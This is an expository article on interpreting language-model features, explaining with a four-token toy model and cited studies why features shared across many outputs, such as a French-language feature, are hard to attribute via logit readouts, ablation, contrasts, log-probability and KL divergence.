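# Attributing the effects of shared internal features in language models to individual outputs

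## What features are and why a shared one is hard to interpret

Suppose a language model is asked, in three separate prompts, for the French words for "big", "dog" and "bread". The correct answers are "grand", "chien" and "pain". Researchers who examine a model's internal activity look for components, called features, that are active in some contexts and silent in others. One feature might be active on all three prompts and correspond roughly to "the output should be French". It contributes to each answer, since without it the model might well have produced an English word. But because it is active on all three prompts, its presence can't explain why the model produced "grand" on one and "chien" on another. A *shared feature* is one that is active on many related prompts whose correct outputs differ.

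Some features in real models are tied to a single language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran parallel translations in ten languages through models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. For each feature, they took its mean activation on one language and subtracted its mean on the others. For most languages, one feature had a much larger difference than the rest. Working out what such a feature contributes to a particular word takes a few more steps, mostly simple arithmetic.

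### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts one token at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vector and adding the result back to it, and much later work relies on this description. The paper calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so researchers can examine what each term contributed.

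After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. (Models rescale the vector just before this step, which complicates the sums a little.) The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Each exponential becomes $e^{z_i + c} = e^c e^{z_i}$, and the factor $e^c$ cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 105, 103, 102 and 100. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two probabilities, $p_i / p_j$, is $e^{z_i - z_j}$.

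So a feature that raises the logit of "grand" by 2 doesn't necessarily make "grand" more likely. If every other token's logit also rises by 2, the probabilities stay the same. This matters little for a feature that promotes a single word, but it comes up constantly with shared features because they tend to raise many tokens together.

### Features as parts of an activation

The obvious units to study would be the model's individual neurons. Unfortunately a single neuron is often active on many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network to rewrite the model's activations in more readable units. The commonest kind is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It writes an activation vector $x$ as

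$$x = b + \sum_i a_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The strengths come from an encoder, $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + \beta_i)$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Training rewards a small error and few active features. The dictionaries are large: those that Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied have about 65,000 features each, for a single layer of a small model.

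A feature thus has two vectors, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats it as the pair, although people often identify it with $d_i$ alone. The vector $w_i$ determines what in the residual stream switches the feature on, and $d_i$ is what the feature adds when it is on. The two can have quite different meanings, and much of the trouble with interpreting features comes from inferring one vector's meaning from the other's.

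Overlooking the error term $\varepsilon$ can spoil a measurement. Suppose a researcher replaces $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature and the output changes. Some of that change comes from losing the feature and some from losing $\varepsilon$. Hoang and colleagues leave $\varepsilon$ out of both runs, so the two reconstructions they compare differ only in the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep $\varepsilon$ in place and edit only the feature's contribution. Either method is fine as long as both runs treat the error the same way.

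A *transcoder* has almost the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reproducing its own input. It can therefore serve as a sparse substitute for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted such a substitute because an MLP layer between two SAE features makes the link between them depend on the whole input. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later one's input direction. The substitution didn't seem to make features much harder to interpret. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38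 SAE features interpretable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, whose features also write to the MLP outputs of later layers.

Features come from training a dictionary, and a different training run can produce different ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies account for 58% of feature activations at the smallest size and 83% at the largest. They tend to reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a new random start. The remaining features vary more from run to run and match the original layer's behavior less well. "A French feature in this dictionary" is therefore a safer description than "the model's French feature".

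### Changing a feature and measuring the result

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it and observe the output. In *ablation*, they remove the feature's contribution by setting $a_i$ to zero, which subtracts $a_i d_i$ from the residual stream, or they set $a_i$ to a reference value such as its average. They then rerun the rest of the model. In *steering*, they add a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream or amplify $a_i$ during the run.

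The resulting change in the logits can arrive by several routes. The *direct effect* is the part that travels down the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any later layer. The *total effect* is the whole change in the output after every later layer has recomputed its contribution. The two can differ greatly. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contributed to that answer mostly through intermediate features that promoted a token with an "A" in the right place, so measuring only the direct effect would have missed most of their contribution.

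### A model with four tokens

A toy model shows why shared features are hard to interpret. Its vocabulary has four tokens: "grand", "big", "chien" and "dog". The prompt asks for the French word for "big", and two features are active. A French feature adds 2 to the logits of the French tokens, "grand" and "chien". A feature for the meaning "large" adds 3 to the logits of "grand" and "big". Nothing else contributes to the logits, and there are no later layers, so each feature's direct effect equals its total effect.

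| Token | French feature | "Large" feature | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grand | +2 | +3 | 5 | 0.839 |
| big | 0 | +3 | 3 | 0.114 |
| chien | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.042 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

The French feature supports "chien" as much as "grand", and the "large" feature supports "big" as much as "grand". "Grand" scores highest because it is the only token that both features support.

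If the prompt instead asks for the French word for "dog", and a feature that adds 3 to "chien" and "dog" replaces the "large" feature, the logits become 2, 0, 5 and 3. "Chien" is now the most likely output, with the same probability of 0.839 that "grand" had. The French feature does the same thing on both prompts. Someone who had studied only the logit of "grand" on the first prompt would have seen the feature supply 2 of the 5 points and might have labelled it "say 'grand'". That label would be wrong even though the measurement was correct, because the feature doesn't favor "grand" over "chien".

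Real models contain similar arrangements, and not only in translation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their small model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gave a 65% probability. One group of features, which they labelled "say a sport", raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports together. A separate path starting from Jordan's name activated basketball features, which raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Suppressing either the "say a sport" features or the Jordan features changed the basketball logit a lot but changed the other group comparatively little, as expected if the two work in parallel. The "say a sport" features play the same role here as the French feature in the toy model.

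### What activating examples leave out

Interpreting a shared feature means determining which outputs it affects, how the effect reaches those outputs, and whether the effect is the same on every prompt.

The standard way of labelling features answers none of these questions. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, gather the passages where the feature is most active, and have a person or another language model summarize what the passages have in common. For a French feature, the passages will be in French. The feature could be detecting French in the text so far or promoting French in the text to come, and the passages fit both equally well because the next word in ordinary French text is nearly always French too. An English prompt asking for a French translation would distinguish the two, but there is no reason to expect such prompts among the top examples. The examples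 also make detection look simpler than it is, because the activation of these features depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word. Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences and found that the Spanish feature became more active on those nouns than when they stood alone, while the French and Korean features became less active.

The examples that activate a feature can suggest the wrong topic for the outputs it affects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but the effect would be hard to guess from the examples. The paper also reports a larger test, in which a judge model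 saw a description and three sets of generated text and had to pick the set produced by steering the described feature. For one family of Gemma-2 features, the judge succeeded 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples and 56% with descriptions based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Activating examples therefore carry some information about a feature's effect on outputs, but less than the promoted tokens do.

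*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of this gap by separating *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly promote particular next tokens. The paper scores each feature on both and finds that features rarely score high on both. One feature in an early layer is active on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", and weaker steering produces nothing relevant. A feature in a late layer has an input score of zero, yet steering with it reliably makes the model mention hair in its story. Someone choosing between these two features by their activating examples would have picked the wrong one for steering.

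The route by which a feature affects the output is even harder to see. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change what a later attention layer attends to without promoting any recognizable token. The feature's top examples show where it was active, but not how the later layer used it.

More careful statistics on activations won't solve this problem. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by how closely their activations were associated with the model's output across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature, a much smaller edit to the activations, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals occur, but their general argument doesn't depend on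 it. Natural prompts show how the output behaves only for the combinations of activations they produce. Removing a feature usually creates a combination outside that range, where two models could differ even if they agreed on every observed prompt. Finding out what removal does therefore requires removing the feature or using the model's own gradients.

Testing whether a feature has the same effect across prompts requires repeating the intervention on many of them. The toy model is unrealistically consistent, since its French feature adds 2 to the same two tokens every time. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting logit changes, on tasks that included translating single words from English into German. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Many had clear descriptions and real causal effects but still changed the output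 differently from one prompt to the next.

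## Which tokens a feature raises or lowers directly

Researchers can calculate a feature's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary with a few multiplications, a method called *direct logit attribution*. They usually look only at the ten or twenty tokens with the highest values. This works well for a feature that promotes a single word, but for a feature shared across a whole language, the top of the list can be nearly useless even though every value is correct.

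### The calculation

Leave normalization aside for a moment. The logit of token $t$ is then the dot product of the final residual stream with $u_t$, the column of the unembedding that belongs to $t$. The residual stream is a sum, so this dot product splits into one piece for each term of the sum. Feature $i$ added $a_i d_i$, and its piece is

$$a_i \,(d_i \cdot u_t)$$

Multiplying $d_i$ by the whole unembedding gives a score for every token. The feature raises tokens with positive scores and lowers those with negative ones. Two tokens can be compared by subtracting one score from the other. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) does this for pairs of verbs such as "has" and "have". In the toy model, the French feature's score for "grand" is 2 higher than its score for "big" and equal to its score for "chien".

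Normalization complicates this. Many models divide the final residual stream by its root mean square, $s$, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. Since $s$ depends on everything in the residual stream, the features no longer have strictly separate contributions. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by running the model on the prompt and holding the denominator at the value it had there. The contribution becomes

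$$c_{i,t} = \frac{a_i \,(g \odot d_i) \cdot u_t}{s}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the French feature has an activation of 5, the product $(g \odot d_i) \cdot u_t$ is 4 for "grand", and $s$ is 10, then the feature adds $5 \times 4 / 10 = 2$ to the logit. Removing the feature from a real model would also change $s$, so ablation can give a slightly different answer even when no later layers are involved.

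The other common approach needs no prompt. Liu and Deng, like several other groups, apply the final normalization to the feature's direction by itself, which they acknowledge is an approximation. When normalization only divides by the root mean square and applies a gain, the wrong denominator rescales every score equally, so the scores change size but the order of the tokens stays the same. For example, a direction of length 1 in a model with 2,304 dimensions has a root mean square of 1/48, so the 4 in the example above becomes 192, which isn't a number of logits. These scores can rank tokens but can't show how much a feature matters on a given prompt.

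Researchers often call the prompt-free version the *logit lens*. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature's activation only rescales the token scores, so their ranking is the same on every prompt. A French feature, for example, has the same token list whether the right answer is "grand" or "chien". If the feature's effect on the output differs between prompts in more than overall size, later layers must cause the difference.

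### Why a top-ten list can miss a language feature

The table compares three invented features in a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 5,000 of them French. Any feature's direction overlaps a little with most tokens' unembedding vectors by chance. In this example, the resulting effects on the tokens' logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| What the feature does | Highest score | Top ten tokens | Mean over French tokens minus mean over the rest |
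|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "grand" by 6 | 6 | "grand", then unrelated tokens | 0.00 |
| Raises every French token by 0.3 | about 2.6 | two or three French tokens, the rest unrelated | 0.30 |
| Acts only through later layers | about 2.6 | unrelated tokens | 0.00 |

The feature for "grand" is easy to recognize from its list of top tokens. The French feature's list looks almost the same as the list for the feature that acts only through later layers, and a reader would probably call both features uninterpretable. There are so many non-French tokens that about 130 of the 95,000 score above 1.8 by chance, so a shift of 0.3 puts few French tokens at the top. Even a list of the top fifty tokens would contain only about eleven French ones.

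The French feature still multiplies the odds of a typical French token against a typical English one by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Four such features acting together would multiply them by about 3.3.

The remedy is to average the contributions over each language's tokens. For a set $L$ of tokens,

$$m_L = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{t \in L} c_{i,t}$$

The next step is to compare the French mean with the means for other languages, since a shift common to all tokens has no effect on the probabilities. Averaging removes most of the scatter: with 5,000 independent tokens, the standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{5000}$, or less than 0.01, so a shift of 0.3 is easy to detect. Real tokens aren't independent, because related words have similar unembedding vectors, so it is safer to run the same calculation on other features from the same layer and see how large their differences are.

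The spread within each language can also show whether a feature raises most of that language's words or only a minority. A feature that raised 500 French food words by 3 and had no effect on other French words would also have a French mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation over French tokens would be about 1.1 instead of 0.6.

Some tokens are hard to sort by language. "Grand" and "pain" are both English and French words, and many tokens are fragments that several languages use. The simplest policy is to leave out the ambiguous tokens. An average over the vocabulary also counts obscure tokens as heavily as likely ones, so it describes the feature's general tendency rather than its effect on the few tokens that are likely on a particular prompt.

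### A case where the readout and ablation agree

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that promotes the word "board" in a two-layer model. The feature is active when the text repeats a word that was earlier followed by "board", as when "black" recurs after "blackboard". Their SAE reconstructs the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's last linear map, so they multiplied the feature's direction by that map and then by the unembedding, and found that "board" was the top token.

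They then removed the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens of text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Places where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss. The ablation agrees with the readout here, but this is close to the best case for agreement, because the feature is in the model's final layer, where nearly all of its effect is direct.

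Even so, "say 'board'" is an incomplete description, because the feature also depends on earlier text, which the unembedding does not show. Kissane and colleagues wrote sentences in which the model confidently predicts "board" although it has not appeared earlier in the text, such as one about fingernails on a chalkboard, and the feature stayed inactive. It became active when they added an earlier "chalkboard".

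The same model has a feature for text about pets, which raises "dog", "pet", "canine" and similar tokens. The feature is shared across only a small group of tokens and raises each one strongly, so the list of them is readable.

### Scoring input and output features

Arad and colleagues use the readout to tell input features from output features. They take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear among these 20. Its *output score* comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature heavily, adding ten times the largest activation that any feature has there. From the 20 tokens they pick the one that the amplified model ranks highest and compute

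$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without amplification. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so for any token near the top the bracket is almost exactly 1, and the score is roughly the probability of the best token on the list.

In one study, researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores near zero. The reverse is true in the last third.

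Selecting features by output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text with all features and 1.1 to 1.4 with only those scoring above 0.9, while discarding features at random made no difference. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the same 20 tokens are used to compute the score and to measure success. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test, in which a judge model rates whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These gains are a good deal smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper's abstract, which is measured against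 the benchmark's published SAE results. Asking the model to include the concept, without steering, scored above 1.07.

The output score is poorly suited to language features. A feature might move the model firmly into French but divide the probability among a thousand French words. If none of them has a probability above 1%, the score can't exceed 0.01. The words the feature promotes may also be missing from the 20, for the reasons in the table above. A low output score therefore shouldn't rule out using a feature to change the language.

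### Describing a feature by its outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned token scores into written descriptions and compared two ways of getting the scores. In the first, they gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the direct readout. In the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random passages, averaged the change in each token's logit, and gave the same model the 20 highest and 20 lowest tokens. The second method runs the whole network, so its scores include the effects of what later layers do with the feature.

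When the judge matched descriptions to steered text, amplification scored 55%, no better than the direct readout's 56%. The two methods also tended to produce similar descriptions. These results are weak evidence that later layers don't matter, since the judge only had to choose among three sets of text and the amplification was artificially strong.

A second test measured how well descriptions capture what activates a feature. Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first set produced a higher average activation. Descriptions based on activating examples generally did better on this test than output-based ones. Combining the two gave the best results overall, scoring 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method for Gemma-2 on both tests.

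The two kinds of description often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features for which both had passed the tests. They judged the two descriptions to be similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the other. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

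### Do activations predict steering after all?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that activations can still be a good guide to choosing features for steering. They took posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They then paired features with the tags those features predicted best, dropped features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the top 50 pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, though prompting did better than both.

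Surprisingly, the output score contributed only modestly. Features chosen solely because they were active on the right posts still steered well. Human-assigned tags may be better labels than the automatic summaries used in earlier comparisons. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the SAE, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the SAE represented best and tuned the steering strength separately for each one, whereas the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark's list of concepts. Their attempt to steer Llama-3.1-8B went poorly.

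*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports less favorable results for selecting features by their activations. Across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best. Other features whose directions resembled that of a trained classifier for the behavior steered about equally well, which suggests that one concept is often split among several features.

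In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's failures, they steered with a feature they had matched to the tag "spain" and asked for an example of a code block. The model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it zero for the concept, presumably because the text never mentioned Spain. Several other country features also made the model switch to the local language. Neither the topic tags used to pick these features nor the rating recorded the change of language.

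### Where the readout fails

In early layers, a coherent token list can be misleading. When Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with one early feature, the model repeated "school", but the top of the feature's token list has forms of "primary". This is probably because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, and Liu and Deng found that almost none of its early features had coherent output lists, compared with more than half in the final layer.

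Direct token effects are harder still to read in the middle layers. In Gemma 2, Liu and Deng found that the share of features with coherent token lists starts high, falls through the middle layers and rises again towards the end. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in the same region. Many of these features probably affect the output by changing what later layers compute. In Gemma, features tend most to engage the next layer's attention at about the depth where readable token lists are rarest.

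The overall share of coherent features, about a quarter for the Gemma models, is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the chosen thresholds. Liu and Deng required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores to be concentrated on few tokens. The share ranged from 10% with stricter thresholds to 50% with looser ones, although the pattern across layers remained. A feature that slightly raises all French tokens would probably fail all three requirements.

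For features that do pass, the readout reflects a real effect on the output. Liu and Deng removed such features on the prompts that activated them most. The logit of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 when they removed a control feature of similar size. That comparison favors the readout, since they measured both effects on a token chosen for the first feature. A fairer test is the change in the whole output distribution, which was also far smaller when they removed the controls.

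Lee and colleagues measured how much of a feature's total effect the readout captures. They amplified features on 100 neutral prompts, listed the 25 tokens that rose furthest in the ranking, and checked how many were among the readout's top 25. The overlap was 12.6% for GPT-2 Small and between 6% and 8.4% for three newer models, or about two or three of the 25 tokens. Features in earlier layers had less overlap. Using gradients to account for later layers helped these features most, but it raised the averages only to between 9% and 15%. The measure is harsh because a token that climbs from the bottom of the ranking to the middle counts for more than one that climbs from second place to first.

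A trained correction doesn't solve the problem either. The *tuned lens* learns a map from each layer's residual stream to the final one, but Lee and colleagues found that it did no better than the plain readout on single features. They suggest that a map trained on full residual streams works poorly on one isolated direction. *Sparse Readout Prism* also shows that two lenses can give different tokens for the same internal state when they differ only in the text used to fit them.

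In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found an attention head that writes a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, in both English and Spanish. A neuron in the MLP that follows reads this signal. It promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The attention layer has a sizable direct effect on the verb prediction, but most of the direct effect favoring the correct verb comes from the MLPs after it. Measuring only the head's direct effect would therefore miss the part of its influence that passes through the MLP neurons.

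## Choosing the token, contrast or group of tokens to explain

A feature's contribution to an output depends on which quantity is measured. In the toy model, removing the French feature lowers the logit of "grand" by 2 and cuts its lead over "big" by 2, but leaves its lead over "chien" unchanged. The feature explains why the word is French, but not why it is "grand" rather than another French word.

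The "large" feature does the reverse. Removing it cuts the lead over "chien" by 3 and leaves the lead over "big" alone.

The table gives several such quantities for the prompt whose answer is "grand". Except in the last row, each number is the value with the feature minus the value without it. Logarithms are natural.

| Quantity | French feature | "Large" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "grand" | 2 | 3 |
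| Logit of "grand" minus the mean logit | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Grand" minus "big" | 2 | 0 |
| "Grand" minus "chien" | 0 | 3 |
| "Grand" minus "dog" | 2 | 3 |
| French tokens against English tokens | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of "grand" | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability of "grand" | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence between the outputs with and without the feature | 0.33 | 0.50 |

All the numbers are correct, but the "large" feature matters more by most of these measures and doesn't matter at all by two of them.

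### One word instead of another

A *contrast* between two tokens is the difference between their logits, $z_t - z_f$, which equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this idea to language models and called the second token the *foil*. They asked which words in the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" led GPT-2 to complete it with "barking". Standard methods often give most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when the foil was "walking", the word "stop" did.

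They made these explanations by replacing the target's output with the difference between target and foil in three existing methods. To see whether this helped people, they had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6% for one method and from 63.1% to 64.6% for another. The share of the second method's explanations that students found useful rose much more, from 47% to 65%.

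Yin and Neubig also tried a model that translates English into French. It had to translate "it", which referred to a vase, as "il" or "elle". The explanation for "il" alone highlighted the English word "vase", and the explanation for "il" rather than "elle" also highlighted the French words "nouveau vase", where the adjective is masculine. All five of their translation examples compare two French words, so a feature that only made the output French would have cancelled out in all of them.

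Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, divide the contrast into parts that add up to it. Their method, ALTI-Logit, calculates how much each token position adds to $z_t - z_f$ at each layer, then traces each position's contents back to the words of the prompt. If a position contributes 10 logits and half its contents came from the word "upon", then "upon" gets 5 of them. The method was better than gradients or erasing words at identifying the word that grammatically determines the choice between, for example, "has" and "have". This is indirect evidence, since a model could choose the right verb using some other word.

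For shared features, the choice of foil matters more than the choice of method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) discuss prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary", and imagine an attention head that raises every name equally. The head's effect cancels out in the contrast between "Mary" and "John", which they count as an advantage because they are looking for the components that choose the name. Someone studying the head would need a foil that isn't a name. Likewise, studying a French feature requires a foil that isn't French, ideally one with the same meaning as the target. A foil that differs in both language and meaning, such as "dog", can't separate the two toy features because it gives both of them credit.

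A contrast can also grow because the foil's logit falls. A feature that only lowered the logit of "big" by 2 would have the same score on "grand" minus "big" as the French feature. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that this is a particular risk when researchers start from a run in which the model strongly prefers the wrong answer. If "big" leads "grand" by 4, any damage that brings the two logits closer together raises the contrast by up to 4, even if it has nothing to do with French. They recommend checking the two tokens separately, but they still trust the logit difference most when several measures disagree.

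### Log-probability and saturation

The log-probability of the correct token needs no foil and is closely related to the loss that models are trained on. Its drawback is that it responds less and less as the model becomes confident. From the softmax formula,

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Let $c_j$ be the change in token $j$'s logit per unit of the feature's activation $a$. Differentiating gives

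$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial a} = c_t - \sum_j p_j c_j$$

The gradient of the target's log-probability is the feature's effect on the target's logit minus its average effect on all tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. So explaining the log-probability also means contrasting the target with a foil, which is the model's whole output, including the target.

Suppose the French feature has an activation of 1, so that $c_j$ is 2 for French tokens and 0 for English ones. French tokens together have a probability of 0.881, so the gradient is $2 - 2 \times 0.881$, or about 0.24. But removing the feature lowers the probability of "grand" from 0.839 to 0.476, which reduces its log-probability by $\log(0.839/0.476)$, or about 0.57.

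The two numbers differ because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change when French is already 88% likely. With the feature switched off, the languages are equally likely and the gradient is 1. The gradient falls to 0.24 as the activation rises to 1, and averages 0.57 over that range. Some researchers therefore use such averages, called integrated gradients. The gap is wider for the "large" feature, which has a gradient of 0.14 and a removal effect of 0.64.

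A stronger feature makes the problem worse. If the French feature added 6 to French logits instead of 2, its contribution to "grand" minus "big" would triple. But removing it would lower the log-probability of "grand" by only 0.69, up from 0.57, and its gradient would drop from 0.24 to 0.015. Ranking features by this gradient would put the stronger feature far below the weaker one. Removing the feature can't lower the log-probability by more than $\log 2$, or 0.693, because the two languages are equally likely without it.

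*DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact version of the gradient formula for changes of any size. It replaces each probability $p_j$ with a weight based on the logarithmic mean of the token's probabilities before and after the change,

$$\ell_j = \frac{p_{1,j} - p_{0,j}}{\log p_{1,j} - \log p_{0,j}}$$

and divides these by their sum so that they add up to one. In the toy model the French tokens then have a total weight of 0.717 instead of 0.881, and $2 - 2 \times 0.717$ gives the correct 0.57. The formula needs the output both with and without the feature, so it explains the result of a removal but can't predict it.

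Another option is the log-odds of the target against all other tokens, $\log[p/(1-p)]$. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so it almost vanishes when $p$ is near 1. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which looks for the training documents responsible for a model's answers. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they would know the right documents. In one test with distracting documents, a simple gradient method using log-probability found 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. The experiment concerns documents rather than features, but the relation between the two gradients is the same.

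Log-odds can understate the effect of a shared feature. In the toy model, the French feature's gradient rises to 1.48, close to its removal effect of 1.75, but the "large" feature's gradient reaches only 0.88, compared with a removal effect of 1.89. This is because "big", the model's strongest wrong answer, has 71% of the probability not assigned to "grand", so it in effect becomes the foil. The log-odds then mostly compare "grand" with "big", and the "large" feature can't affect that comparison.

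Plain probability saturates too, and it exaggerates effects near the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide features that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda took two attention heads known to push GPT-2 away from the correct name, copied each head's activation into a run on an altered prompt, and measured the change in the correct name's probability. That probability averaged 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could lower it by more than that, and one head fell short of their detection threshold. With an alteration that cut the probability to 0.0005, they detected neither head using probability but both using the logit difference. For the same reason, a feature that suppresses French would be hard to detect from the probability of "grand"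 on a prompt the model was going to answer in English anyway.

The choice of measure can also change which part of a model looks important. In another experiment, on recalling facts, Zhang and Nanda found that the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

### Measures that use the whole vocabulary

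A raw logit has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, therefore subtract the average unembedding vector from the target's, so that a component gets credit only for raising the target's logit more than it raises the average logit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centering the log-probabilities gives the same result as centering the logits, which is useful for commercial models that reveal only log-probabilities.

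Centering removes a shift shared by the entire vocabulary, but it can leave most of a shift shared only by the tokens of one language. In the toy model it halves the French feature's contribution, but only because half the vocabulary is French. In the earlier example, with 5,000 French tokens out of 100,000, a feature that adds 2 to each French token raises the mean by only 0.1, so its centered contribution is 1.9 for both "grand" and "chien".

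KL divergence compares the complete output distributions. If $p$ is the output with the feature and $q$ the output without it, the divergence is

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after changing a feature can catch effects on tokens nobody thought to check, so it is useful for finding out whether the feature does anything. But it is never negative and doesn't show which tokens became more or less likely, so a feature that promotes French and one that suppresses it can have the same score. It also makes small effects look smaller, because for slight changes it is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. Halving the logit changes therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

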